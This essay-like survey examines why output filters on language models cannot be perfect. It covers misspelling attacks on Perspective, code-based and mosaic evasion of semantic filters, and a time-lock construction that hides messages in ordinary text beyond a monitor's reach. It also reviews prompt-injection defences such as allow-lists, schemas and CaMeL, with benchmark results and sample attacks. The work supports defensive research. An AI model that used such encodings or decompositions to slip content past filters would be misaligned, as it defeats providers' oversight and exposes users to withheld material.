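In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues misspelled the insulting words in sentences that Perspective, an early classifier, had rated as toxic, and the scores fell sharply. An extra letter in "idiot" reduced one sentence's score from 84% to 20%. Perspective also gave high scores to some harmless sentences that denied an insult, so it seems to have relied heavily on individual words. The researchers picked their examples to show that small changes could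 work, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary misspelling would have succeeded.

Google later replaced the model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement, which reads characters and learns how to group them, so it needs no fixed vocabulary of words or tokens. The researchers also tested it on disguised spellings because commenters often use them.

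More recent classifiers handle misspellings better, but not perfectly. Górski and colleagues tested a Polish classifier and found that, when the text wasn't repaired first, altered spellings changed fewer than a tenth of its decisions on average. Altered spellings also made Oblakov and colleagues' classifier flag harmless requests more often, and the "what the" example shows one way this can happen.

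Ball and colleagues tested two published filter models on prompts written to get around a chatbot's rules. Both filters let a sizeable share through, and encoding the prompts increased that share in most cases. The test used ciphers and other encodings, so it provides little evidence about misspelling. The researchers also counted every answer that passed the output filter, including some that may have been harmless.

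Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, will run the service only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and planned to accept no new usage requests after February. One reason it gives is lower demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no help with moving to another. Researchers who want to repeat older experiments after the shutdown, such as the word-ban test on GPT-2, will have to score the texts with something else.

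### When any answer could be in code

Better training can reduce a classifier's errors, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that no semantic output filter can avoid them entirely. Their theorem is easiest to see with a model that can write only four answers: "heck", "bus", "tea" and "rain". The provider forbids swearing, which rules out only "heck".

Now suppose that a user has told the model to swap "heck" and "tea". The model writes "tea" where it would have written "heck", and the user knows what it means. By the invariance property, a semantic filter has to block a reversible rewriting of a forbidden text if the reader can undo it. It therefore has to block "tea" for this user. Other users may know other codes:

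| Code the user knows | Answer that means "heck" |
|---|---|
| None | heck |
| Swap "heck" and "bus" | bus |
| Swap "heck" and "tea" | tea |
| Swap "heck" and "rain" | rain |

The filter has access to the answer but not the code. Each of the four answers could mean "heck" to somebody, so the filter has to block them all. The only other consistent policy is to forbid no meanings.

The general proof works the same way. Let Σⁿ be the set of all strings of at most n tokens, and suppose the permitted set P contains some of them but not all. Pick a permitted string x and a forbidden string y, and let g swap the two and leave every other string unchanged. A user may know g and could then recover y from x, so the filter has to forbid x. This contradicts the assumption that x is permitted. Therefore P is either empty or the whole of Σⁿ.

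With four answers there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 reversible rewritings, and each answer stands for "heck" in six of them. If the user and the model had picked one of the 24 at random, the answer would give the filter no information about whether the original was "heck". A better classifier wouldn't help, because the text it receives doesn't contain that information.

The theorem also holds only if the model can carry out any rewriting it is asked for. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that language models often make arithmetic mistakes and might therefore fail at some rewritings, unless they had tools such as a code interpreter. The 2024 version of their paper added that GPT-4 was already impressive at encrypting its answers.

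### What the theorem leaves open

The proof depends on requiring the filter to block an answer if any user might read something forbidden into it, however unlikely that is. A prison officer who reads inmates' letters would fail by the same standard, since "the weather is fine" could always be a signal. A provider can instead define its rule for readers who know ordinary English and perhaps a few common ciphers. That rule permits "tea" and avoids the contradiction. It doesn't protect against private codes, but the provider could not have had that protection anyway.

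Some codes also contain what the provider wants to withhold. A user who arranges for "tea" to mean "heck" has already written "heck". This hardly matters for a single word, but if "tea" is to stand for a page of secret instructions, the code has to include the page, and anyone who can write that code doesn't need the model's answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that attackers usually don't know the permitted answers in advance and would have to use a general method, such as a cipher.

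A cipher is a more realistic threat, because its rule is short and works on text the user has never seen. But a filter can detect simple ciphers. For example, it can recognise that "ifdl", which is "heck" with every letter shifted one place, isn't English. It could block all unreadable text, but it would then also block random passwords and DNA sequences. Or it could undo all 25 possible shifts and check each result against a word list. If the list contained "heck", the filter would block any answer that mentions LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, because "ligo" is "heck" shifted four places.

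The filter in the theorem checks only the answer. But the model normally learns the code from the user's request, so a filter that reads both the request and the answer can detect that "tea" means "heck". Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't apply to such filters. The filter still has to interpret the request, which may describe a complicated rewriting or refer to something outside the conversation.

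Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't predict how often a filter will be wrong. A filter that stopped 95% of the swearing and wrongly blocked one harmless answer in 1,000 would fail to meet the theorem's standard and still be useful to most providers. The theorem matters more for information that would do serious damage if it leaked even once. Glukhov and colleagues say they studied worst cases, and that the field may settle for evidence that a system is usually safe.

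### Programs and Rice's theorem

Glukhov and colleagues' second argument is about computer code. Chatbots write programs, and a provider may want to block those that do harm when run. But it can be hard to tell from a program's text what the program will do. For example, `print("he" + "ck")` displays "heck" on the screen, but a search of the code for "heck" finds nothing.

This program is easy to judge by reading it, but no method can judge every program, because of the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the result is that it will stop and stops if the result is that it won't, so the checker would be wrong either way.

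No filter can always tell whether a program will ever display "heck". For any program Q, we can build a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then displays "heck". The new program displays the word if and only if Q stops, so a filter that could always tell would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Being malware is such a property if it depends on what the program does.

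The paper then claims more than the theorem supports. Its summary of the argument calls censoring text by its semantic content undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it correctly in every case. But Rice's theorem is about what programs do when they run, so it doesn't show that no algorithm can tell whether "Oh heck, we missed the train" contains swearing. Glukhov and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the result covers only programs.

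They also concede that the result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A machine with s bits of memory can be in at most 2^s different states. If it runs for more steps than that without stopping, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Running the program for long enough would therefore settle the question. But a kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so the method is useless in practice. Similarly, there are only finitely many programs below a given length, so a list of the right verdicts exists in principle, but somebody would have to work them out.

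A provider can also allow the filter to err on one side, by approving only programs it can fully analyse, such as short ones without loops, and rejecting the others. The theorem allows this because it only rules out a filter that is right about every program. Antivirus software works under the same theoretical limit and is still worth having, although malware authors keep finding ways past it.

### Harmless answers that add up to a forbidden one

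A user can also collect several permitted answers and put them together. The players on Roblox who split "number" over two messages did this with letters. Glukhov and colleagues call the general technique a mosaic prompt. They describe a forbidden text w as a set of permitted parts e₁, …, eₙ and a structure S that combines them:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

Their examples are malicious programs whose components all have legitimate uses. If a user requests each component in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one answer at a time has no basis for blocking any of them.

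This affects word lists and semantic classifiers alike, because every answer really is permitted. A provider can compare the conversations in one account, but it can't see what the same person asked from another account or another company's model. Filtering the requests may not help, since each request is also harmless by itself. Glukhov and colleagues compare this to a loophole in Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in which several robots each perform a harmless task and together poison someone.

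Even if a filter permits only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", each answer can carry one bit of information. Computers commonly store an English letter in eight bits, so 32 answers are enough to transmit "heck". A page of 2,000 characters would need 16,000. The user would then have the whole page, although the filter never let through a forbidden answer. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that only a filter with a single possible output stops such a leak completely. But their construction assumes that nobody checks the requests, and a provider would probably notice someone asking thousands of strange yes-or-no questions.

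Combining answers often takes a lot of knowledge, because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who asks for the letters "h", "e", "c" and "k" one by one learns nothing, because they already had to know the word. The technique is most useful to people who could do the whole job themselves and want to save time. The paper mentions studies in which researchers used it to produce phishing material quickly and cheaply. The technique may also fail if the answers go to a tool instead of a person. An email program, for instance, may have no way to combine two harmless commands into a harmful one.

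### A message locked inside ordinary text

Ball and colleagues later proved a result that doesn't require a secret code or several conversations. In their setting, the filter checks both the request and the answer, and it may use more computing time than the model. It still can't find a harmful message if the reader has much more computing time than the filter.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers p and q to get n, picks a number r, and publishes n and r. To solve the puzzle, one has to square r again and again, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

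solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Let p = 7, q = 11 and r = 2, so that n = 77, and let t = 10. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4, the maker only has to calculate 2⁴ = 16. With numbers this small anyone can find the factors, but real puzzles use primes that are hundreds of digits long. A puzzle with a trillion squarings would take almost 12 days at a million squarings a second. Extra computers don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

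The puzzle can be hidden in normal prose. A language model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it needs random bits. If "dear" and "no" are equally likely to come next, one bit decides between them. Someone who knows the probabilities can recover the bits from the finished text. Ball and colleagues build a model that replaces the random bits with a puzzle and an encrypted message, both processed to look random. The answer reads like any other answer about trains. A reader with enough time recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and uses the solution to decrypt the message.

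Their theorem states that, for any model M with enough variety in its answers, there is another model M′ whose harmful answers no efficient filter can tell apart from M's ordinary ones. The measure of harm takes the hidden message into account. In the formal version, the filter can run for up to 2^(ελ) steps, where λ sets the size of the puzzle and ε is a constant between 0 and 1, while solving the puzzle takes about 2^λ squarings. The theorem assumes that nobody can take a large shortcut through the squarings without knowing the factors of n. A companion theorem covers filters that check the request, but it requires the filter to be much faster than the model, because in that case the model has to solve the puzzle.

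M′ is a model someone deliberately built to hide messages. The theorem doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would hide them, or that a user could easily make it do so. Anyone decoding a message also needs the original model's probabilities. The result is most relevant to an outside auditor judging a company's model from its answers alone. Ball and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to inspect the model's internals.

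They also write that no syntactic filter will work in the worst case. This is true if "work" means keeping harmful content from the reader. But a word list would still guarantee that the visible answer doesn't contain "heck", whatever someone could decode from the text.

### Whether the mathematics of 2026 changes the result

A theorem that relies on a computation being hard could lose its basis if someone finds a faster method. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n yes-or-no variables can be true. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√(log n)) steps, and that it gives nothing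 new for many other hard problems.

The new algorithm doesn't help factor n in a time-lock puzzle either. One can write factoring as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has more variables than the number has binary digits. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows almost as fast as the number of variables, while in the best known factoring methods it grows roughly with the cube root of the number of digits. The algorithm also has no practical use at present. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

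The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November doesn't weaken the assumption. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it shows that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. This proves that the problem is hard in one model of computation, but doesn't provide a faster way to solve any problem.

News about encryption is more relevant, because the puzzle uses the same kind of number as the RSA encryption system. Scientific American reports that the largest RSA number factored so far is tiny compared with those in use. But on 27 November the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies would soon publish a major theoretical advance in breaking codes. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) expected the advance to pose no imminent danger to deployed systems, and had heard only rumours of more serious breaks. A week later,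 in *AI*, Parekh (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the US National Security Agency had urged an immediate move to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately disclosed unknown weaknesses in current systems, though government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. None of this shows that anyone can break RSA or speed up the squarings.

If someone did, Ball and colleagues' proof would no longer support their conclusion. Cryptographers have built time-lock puzzles on other problems, including one that may withstand quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their construction works with any time-lock puzzle. Glukhov and colleagues' arguments would be unaffected, because they don't depend on any computation being slow.

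## Permitting only approved outputs

Because misspellings easily defeat word lists, Glukhov and colleagues propose a fairly small allow-list instead, which blocks everything not on it. They had already outlined this approach in the body of their 2023 version.

### From a request to a template

A list of complete sentences would be little use to an email assistant, which has to mention names and dates. The approved outputs are therefore templates with slots. Glukhov and colleagues define a prompt template as a sequence of n tokens:

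T = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ), where each tᵢ is in Σ ∪ V

Here Σ is the ordinary vocabulary and V is a separate vocabulary of variables. Each variable points to content that the system has extracted or generated from the original text and stored elsewhere. If we treat words as tokens, "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date] at [Time] for [Topic]" has ten tokens, six from Σ and four from V.

The paper's example is an assistant with access to a user's email. Suppose the user types "Get Priya and Tom together on Thursday at 3, this hecking budget is a mess". A classifier picks the closest approved request, "Please schedule a meeting with [Attendees] for [Date] at [Time]." The system stores "Priya and Tom", "Thursday" and "15:00" under the three variables. The template has no variable for the complaint about the budget, so the system drops the complaint, including the word "hecking".

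Incoming email is riskier because anyone can write it. Suppose that Tom replies "What the h3ck, I'm busy on Thursday, can we discuss the budget on Friday at 10?" Instead of writing a summary freely, the assistant chooses an approved one:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose a template | [Sender] requests a meeting on [Date] at [Time] for [Topic] |
| Store the content | Tom; Friday; 10:00; the budget |
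| Fill the slots | Tom requests a meeting on Friday at 10:00 for the budget |

A provider could create useful templates by grouping similar past requests and writing one template for each group. People can then check every template before the assistant uses it.

### What the provider can guarantee

An allow-list blocks "h3ck", "ifdl" and "good grief" without interpreting them, because none of them is an approved output.

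An encrypted answer gets through only if it happens to match an approved one, which Glukhov and colleagues consider extremely unlikely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If the provider has approved 1,024 of them, a random string has about a 1 in 10⁴⁴ chance of being approved.

The provider can therefore guarantee that every output comes from a set that people have checked, whatever the user asks or the model would have written. But an approved output can still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes Tom's message for a thank-you note, the user reads that Tom is grateful and misses the meeting. A railway chatbot could show the approved reply "Your train is on time" when the train has been cancelled.

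The slots may also contain harmful text. If [Topic] accepts any text, the summary could end with "for the h3cking budget". Glukhov and colleagues suggest limiting the slots to approved values too, and having ordinary software fill them in. This works for dates, times and names from an address book, but not for topics, because a meeting can be about anything.

Checking each output separately does not show that a series of them is harmless, because a user could combine harmless answers into a harmful one. To check every combination of five answers in advance, a provider with 1,024 templates would have to examine about 10¹⁵ sequences. Glukhov and colleagues concede that such a check could require unreasonable resources.

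### How much one answer can convey

A message of b bits can take 2^b different forms, so a choice among k answers conveys at most log₂ k bits. With 1,024 templates the limit is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A user who had agreed on a code with the model could then receive the 32 bits of "heck" in four answers, not the 32 needed when the filter permits only "yes" and "no". The table shows how many answers a page of 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, would take:

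| Approved answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed for the page |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16,000 |
| 32 | 5 | 3,200 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,600 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 800 |

Expanding the list from 1,024 templates to more than a million only doubles the amount of information each answer can leak. The main drawback of a longer list is the work of checking it.

The slots in a template can convey much more information than the choice of template. A date within the next year and a time to the nearest half hour allow 365 × 48 = 17,520 combinations, or about 14 bits. A topic of 100 letters and spaces adds about 475 bits.

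The limit applies to the amount of information, not to the harm it can do. A single bit can reveal whether a patient has tested positive for a disease.

### What users lose

The summary of Tom's message leaves out that he is annoyed, which the user might want to know. A message that fits no template is a bigger problem, because the assistant has to either choose a poor match or say nothing useful.

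In the strictest version, the provider approves the requests as well as the answers. If the model always gives the same answer to the same request, the provider can run each approved request once, store the results and switch the model off, so nobody can exploit its weaknesses. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the system is then a lookup table, and they acknowledge that it would be far less useful than the model.

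An allow-list can also block an approved message because of a trivial difference in form. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a program that had to upload a status report while an attacker tried to make it include a secret. A filter that accepted only the exact approved text blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both harmless reports because their formatting differed slightly. Normalising the formatting first let both harmless reports through and still stopped both attacks. With so few runs, the test shows only that the problem can occur and that normalisation can fix it.

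### Outputs that must fit a schema

Many developers restrict the form of a model's output with a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of value each field accepts. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, note that most model providers support this feature, called structured outputs. The software can enforce a schema by masking tokens that would break it, much as it can ban a word while the model writes.

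A railway chatbot might use this schema:

| Field | Permitted values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Status | on time, delayed or cancelled | 1.6 bits |
| Delay in minutes | whole number from 0 to 240 | 7.9 bits |
| Message | 200 letters and spaces | 951 bits |

The status and delay fields cannot contain "heck" in any spelling, but the message field can contain "what the hekc" and still fit the schema. The provider then needs a word list or a classifier for that field, and these miss some banned text and block some harmless text. Removing the field would solve the problem, but the chatbot could no longer explain where the replacement bus leaves from.

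A large enough number can encode text. The computer codes for the letters of "heck", read as one number, make 1,751,475,051. A delay of at most 240 minutes is too small for this, but a long list of such numbers could spell out a whole page, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of output by how much information they can carry. A true-or-false answer carries one bit, a choice from a fixed list carries a limited amount, and free text has no fixed limit. A provider can then allow a true-or-false answer where it would not allow free text from the same source.

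### Keeping untrusted text away from the part that acts

Agents are systems in which a language model takes actions, such as sending emails or paying bills. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that the agent reads, hoping the agent will obey it. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions has the same weakness as a word list, because the attacker can reword the instruction.

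Some designs therefore restrict what the agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several. The simplest is an allow-list of actions. For example, a customer service agent might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. The agent never receives the results of its actions, so text in those results cannot influence it.

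Other designs divide the work between two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. One model reads untrusted text but cannot act, and the other acts without ever reading that text. Glukhov and colleagues suggest combining this arrangement with prompt templates. They would assign each part of a system a level of trust and normally block information from flowing from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. An approved template could still pass because an attacker cannot add words to it.

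Jacob and colleagues let only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list pass from the model that reads untrusted text to the model that acts. In their shopping agent, the reading model gives each customer review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. With only 121 possible pairs of scores, a review can convey at most 6.9 bits, and an instruction hidden in it never reaches the buying model. The success rate of the tested attacks fell to zero for this agent and for two others, one that scheduled meetings and one that fixed software bugs. A dishonest review can still affect the scores, so the agent uses the median of all reviews.

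### CaMeL and similar systems

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a better-known system of this kind. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. When the program needs something from an email or web page, a second model extracts it and returns a value that the planning model does not read. Each value has a label recording its source, and the software checks the labels before risky actions. The program works like an allow-list for a single task, because the agent can take only the steps in it.

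Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Singh and Srinivasa cite CaMeL's original result of 77% of tasks solved, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found a much larger loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on the whole benchmark, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models:

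| Test of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all environments | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, label checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, label checks off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the original 77%, because the models, tasks and adaptations differ. But Garby and colleagues tested the same two models with and without the checks, and the checks nearly halved the number of completed tasks. Even without the checks, few attacks succeeded, because many needed an action that the program did not contain.

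Costa and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their own system, FIDES, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its checks on. These are the shares of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
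| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The tested version of FIDES did not force outputs into a schema, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it. The results therefore measure the effect of the labels and the separation of the two models, not of the limit a schema puts on information. FIDES completed more tasks with OpenAI's stronger o1 model, so some of the drop in completed tasks came from GPT-4o's difficulty in using the system.

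*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes another system, which completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack but one. In that case, the user had asked for one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the first hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because it searches the output for a string, in this case the other hotel's name, which appeared in the quoted reviews.

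A fixed program is harder to write for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the planning model must anticipate pop-ups, missing buttons and other surprises. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such tasks. Its programs averaged about 41 actions, compared with five on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected agent solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts.

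Foerster and colleagues also showed that misleading content on the screen can make the program follow the wrong branch. The planning model wrote every branch, just as the provider approved every template in the email assistant, but neither system is guaranteed to choose the right one.

### When an action needs free text

Some tasks require free text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has a model format the entries, and emails the result. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another email, but it can rewrite the whole body, so the boss might receive "Oh heck, I quit". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) draws the same distinction for two-model agents in general, where an injection cannot add an action but can corrupt an answer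 that the program then uses.

The label checks can block actions that depend on untrusted text, but some tasks require such actions. For example, an agent asked to pay the bill in a file has to take the account number and the amount from that file. Garby and colleagues consider letting an untrusted value through only if it appears on a fixed list of n values, which should limit an attacker's influence to log₂ n bits per value. But they note that the list cannot contain the account number of every possible payee.

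Their own agent instead lets the planning model mark particular values as trusted before it has read any untrusted text. Only two of 1,296 attacks on this agent succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Disabling the marking blocks this attack, but it also prevents the agent from paying genuine bills described in files. With one of the models, Qwen3.7-plus, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5%.

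A stricter schema would not have helped, because a false bill can contain a valid account number and a plausible amount. To reject the bill, the agent would need information about whom the user owes.
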